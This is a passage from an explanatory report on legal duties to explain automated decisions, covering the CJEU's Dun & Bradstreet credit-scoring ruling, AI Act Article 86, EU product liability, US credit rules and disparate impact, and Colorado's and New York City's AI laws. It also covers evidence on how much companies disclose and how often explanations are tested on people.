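In October 2019 the court found that the firm had broken the law. The firm had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the firm gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused, saying that the firm had already done enough.

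CK then went to a second court, which saw clear signs that the firm's explanation was false. The score it had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, yet its actual profiling had led to the refusal. The court's expert thought that she needed, at a minimum:

- the personal data that the firm had used
- the formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

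The expert also wanted the firm to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The second court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. The Court of Justice replied that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It would not be enough for the firm to hand over a complex formula or describe every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

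The words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness. A firm could break the law by giving an applicant a clear but approximate post-hoc explanation that misstates what its model did. An applicant who has only the explanation can't detect the misstatement, and CK's court noticed the problem only because her disclosed score didn't fit the decision.

The Court also ruled on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would endanger a company's business secrets, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains. The Court rejected such a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera (private) review. An applicant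 may therefore have to rely on a public body to check the explanation for her, so her right to an explanation depends partly on accountability.

The case also shows that enforcement can fail. When the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years had passed since CK won a final decision, and nobody had enforced it.

The Court had already held in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A scoring firm can therefore no longer avoid the duty to explain just by saying that the lender made the decision. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not properly answered customers who asked why an automated system had refused them credit cards despite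 their good credit.

### A new right with little to apply to

The GDPR's right generally doesn't apply if a person makes the decision after properly considering the case. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers some of these decisions. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems as the basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. People who believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

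In their legal opinion *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) write that the European Parliament added the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act late in the negotiations. They regard it as the only true individual right in an act that otherwise resembles product safety law. It covers systems for screening job applicants, marking students' work, deciding on welfare benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. They read it as applying whenever an organisation uses the system in a way that could substantially influence the result. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, and they think the SCHUFA ruling had removed much of the need for it.

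The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date of the AI Act. The European Union amended the act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, but the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, two other provisions leave the right with little to apply to, so it is difficult to say when it begins in practice.

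- Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. For uses such as credit and hiring, they begin on 2 December 2027.
- Most high-risk systems that are already on the market by then will stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

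A lender could therefore argue that it need not answer requests under Article 86 before December 2027, or even after that if it keeps its old scoring system. A court might disagree, since the legislators could have explicitly postponed Article 86 but did not. Until this is settled, refused applicants have a stronger claim under the GDPR.

### The duty to explain and the evidence to do it with

Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, but that organisation often lacks the necessary information. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an article with Ana Jankov, Piernot describes how a single decision can depend on a model, data sources, software and business rules that several companies control. An employer that uses a hosted model may record its inputs and outputs, but not the model's version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved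 or the thresholds applied afterwards. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the decision.

Better explanation methods cannot help if nobody knows which version of the model produced the decision. An analyst has to run the model to calculate Shapley values or search for a counterfactual, and the result may describe a different version. The records that Bryson recommends developers keep would help the employer only if it had access to them.

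The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that help users interpret the outputs and to build in automatic event logging. Users will have to keep those logs for at least six months. All three duties are in the postponed sections, so on a literal reading, organisations had to start explaining decisions 16 months before anyone had to give them the evidence they needed or preserve it.

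Regulators are better placed than applicants to demand evidence. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office can order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it. The office can also inspect the company's premises, fine it, and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. With these powers, the office comes close to the forum that Bovens described, but they cover only some systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model or those embedded in the largest online platforms.

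National authorities have to supervise most credit and hiring systems, but many countries have been slow to appoint them, although the deadline was August 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the amendments, lists only five countries that had formally notified the Commission of their contact points, and three whose decisions weren't yet final. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) expected the appointments to continue for months or years. The delay could also affect equality bodies such as Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, because the amended act has them request a company's AI documentation through these authorities, though they keep any existing power to ask the company directly.

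The amendments also make it easier to test for unfairness. Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing who belongs to each group, and the GDPR restricts the use of that information. The makers and users of any AI system may now process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the new provision explicitly does not require anyone to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. Makers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but only once the postponed rules take effect. Ordinary equality law, under which the Finnish applicant won his case, applies in the meantime.

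### Liability when nobody can explain the harm

The European Union's revised product liability directive explicitly includes software and AI, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive addresses opaque systems by making both easier to prove.

1. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the company to present this evidence in an understandable form.
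2. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If the case is so technically complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulty even after disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant then has to show only that they are likely.

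The company can rebut each presumption. Under the old rules, the patient whose chest pain a triage tool classified as non-urgent could lose the case because nobody could find out why the tool gave that answer. If the tool comes onto the market after the new rules' start date, its maker may lose for that reason instead, which gives the maker a motive to keep good records and build systems it can explain.

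These presumptions determine which party should lose when there is not enough evidence to decide the question. They do not require anyone to build a causal model, and a court can presume causation without establishing the actual cause.

The directive would do little for someone refused a loan, because it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone. The Commission proposed a companion directive to make it easier to sue over other harms from AI, including discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025. Each country must also write the adopted directive into its own law, and no court has yet had a chance to apply the new rules to a product they cover.

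### American lenders must give reasons

People refused credit in the United States have had a right to know the reasons since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, told lenders that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons.

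The reasons can still lack detail. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at the address for too short a time, or why that matters. Such a notice resembles a feature attribution without the numbers. It might help an applicant find a mistake in her file, but it need not include what would have changed the decision.

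The right to reasons that people have when refused a credit card does not extend to every important decision. Brookings cites the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to prison after considering his COMPAS risk score. Loomis objected that he could not examine how the score worked, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. The state's supreme court allowed the use of the score in 2016, with warnings to judges about its limits, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

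### Federal policy on unequal outcomes

American law has dealt with unequal outcomes between groups partly through disparate impact liability, which covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The claimant does not have to prove intent to discriminate.

The CFPB removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that most of the about 64,500 comments on the rule opposed it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation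 B* reports that the agency that supervises national banks has also removed disparate impact from its guidance.

Lenders still have a federal duty to explain refusals, but the regulation no longer contains the duty most relevant to group fairness. Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to part-time workers, most of whom are women. The lender must still tell a refused applicant that her employment counted against her. But the CFPB will no longer ask whether the model refuses women disproportionately, or whether another model would predict repayment just as well with a smaller gap between women and men.

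Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and since 2024 they have not had to defer to agencies on how to read a statute. Congress explicitly included disparate impact in employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015. Rewriting Regulation B does not remove it from either area, though an agency can stop bringing cases.

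States can also act alone, and Massachusetts has enforced fairness and explanation together in one case. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The state's attorney general had alleged that Earnest's automated underwriting disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants, partly through a variable based on the loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general also alleged that the company had sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusals.

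### Colorado's change of course

Colorado has dropped a duty of fairness from its AI law but kept duties to explain. In 2024 it became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, which would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the replacement omits that requirement.

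Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, housing and loans. Users of these tools must give notice in advance, keep records for three years, explain decisions in plain language, and let people correct their data and get a meaningful human review, according to Particle's news summary *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. The law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

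These rights may benefit individuals in Colorado, who can correct a wrong income figure or have a person reconsider their case. But each right depends on someone who has received a bad decision choosing to pursue it. The abandoned duty would have required organisations to look for patterns that no single applicant can see. Other laws against discrimination remain in force, but they are mostly used after the harm has occurred.

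Explanation requirements may be easier to pass because a company can often meet them without changing its model. Comparing results by group is more likely to reveal something the company must fix or defend in court. This could explain why legislators in Colorado and regulators in Washington kept explanation requirements but removed those for comparing results by group, although both also had wider political reasons.

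### What happened when New York required audits

New York City tried to require comparisons between groups. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. The employer must publish these ratios and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

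The city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a very unequal one. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the rejected candidates were qualified, so the ratios measure demographic parity, not error rates. Disclosure is supposed to be the main pressure on employers, through embarrassment or the threat of a lawsuit under other laws.

In 2024 Lucas Wright and co-authors reported that 155 student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit results from only 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers called this result "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or exempt from it. Some employers may not have used automated tools at all, and the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, which leaves each employer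 to decide whether its own tool qualifies.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Staff on the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

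Complaints were likely to be rare, because rejected candidates seldom know that software rejected them. The 17 potential cases suggest that an authority that actively looks for cases will find more, and that it won't need to explain any of the software's outputs to do so.

Lenders may not be much better, since some in Finland had still not checked their scoring criteria eight years after the Svea Ekonomi ruling.

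### How much companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose on topics such as training data, computing power, tests and how people use their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

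The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from a harder test, since the 2025 edition changed many of the questions and included different companies. IBM scored 95, which shows that companies can disclose much more than most do. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models once people were using them. The index measures only disclosure, so a high score is not evidence that a company's models are fair or accurate.

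Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The 2025 index appeared only four months after these duties began, and the Commission could not fine companies for breaching them until August 2026, so the score is a poor measure of the law's eventual effect.

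Smaller developers often leave out the most useful information. Researchers who examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, found that fewer than one in five had a completed limitations section. Even fewer had a completed evaluation section, while training sections were much more common. Mitchell and Gebru's format has spread widely, but many developers who use it leave out the results for different groups that made it valuable.

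Medical regulators have not consistently required separate results for different groups of patients. In a 2024 review of 692 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 3.6% of the public summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. The makers may have given the agency more information privately, but a hospital reading the public summary usually can't tell whether a device works as well for black patients as for white ones.

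### How often researchers test explanations on people

Legal duties to explain are based on the assumption that explanations help somebody, but most researchers who develop explanation methods don't test this. Ashley Suh and co-authors (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. They found terms suggesting an evaluation with people in 253 of them, and 128 papers, or 0.7% of the total, included a study with people.

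This is probably an underestimate, because a search for particular terms misses studies that use other words, and many papers on explainability do not set out to introduce a method for users. Meike Nauta and co-authors had earlier read about 300 papers from leading conferences that did. One in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three evaluated it only with selected examples. The share therefore depends heavily on which papers are counted, but even by the higher estimate, most new methods were published without a user test.

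Companies have also had trouble giving explanations to the public. According to Brookings, people at organisations that used explanation methods cited privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good information in real time. Most importantly, the organisations were unclear about what the explanations were for. Designers at IBM described a conflict between explaining a system and protecting proprietary data. Both studies date from 2020, so they are better evidence of why engineers were at first the main users of these methods than of what companies do now.

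### Causal methods in use

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many deployed AI systems use causal methods, so the available evidence is indirect. Microsoft and Uber have released free software for estimating the effects of interventions, which suggests that they and others find it useful. Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke reported in 2017 that several large technology companies each ran more than 10,000 online experiments a year, typically by showing different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors.

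Those experiments are interventions in Pearl's sense, but they mostly help a company decide which version of a page to keep. They don't show that the models behind its pages contain a causal graph, or whether any bank uses a structural causal model to advise refused borrowers. There is no count of models that rest on causal knowledge, partly because the official lists don't require anyone to report this. Regulators do ask companies about accuracy, bias and documentation, so researchers can at least try to measure those.

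### Duties on paper and in practice

| Aim | Legal duty | Official standard | Observed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | EU: an intelligible account of the principles actually applied, and a wider right under Article 86 that has little to apply to yet. US: principal reasons for credit refusals. Colorado: plain-language explanations from 2027 | Part of transparency in the European list, a separate item for NIST | A fine in Hamburg and a settlement in Massachusetts, but a final ruling in Vienna unenforced for over five years. Between 0.7% and 20% of papers test explanations on people, depending on the count |
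| Causal reasoning | No general duty to use it. EU courts may presume the cause of an injury | In neither list | No count of deployed systems. Experiments are common at large technology companies |
| Fairness | EU: equality law now, bias checks for high-risk systems from December 2027. US: disparate impact removed from federal lending rules, but still in employment and housing law | In both lists | Audit results found for 18 of 391 New York employers. Some Finnish lenders had not checked their criteria |
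| Accountability | EU: supervision under the AI Act, and easier claims for injury from products marketed after 9 December 2026. Colorado: human review from 2027 | In both lists | Many national authorities in the EU not yet appointed. New York City found one case of non-compliance where state auditors found at least 17 potential ones |
| Transparency | EU: documentation and training-data summaries for general-purpose models. New York City: published hiring audits | In both lists | Average disclosure score of 41 out of 100. Fewer than one in five model cards cover limitations |
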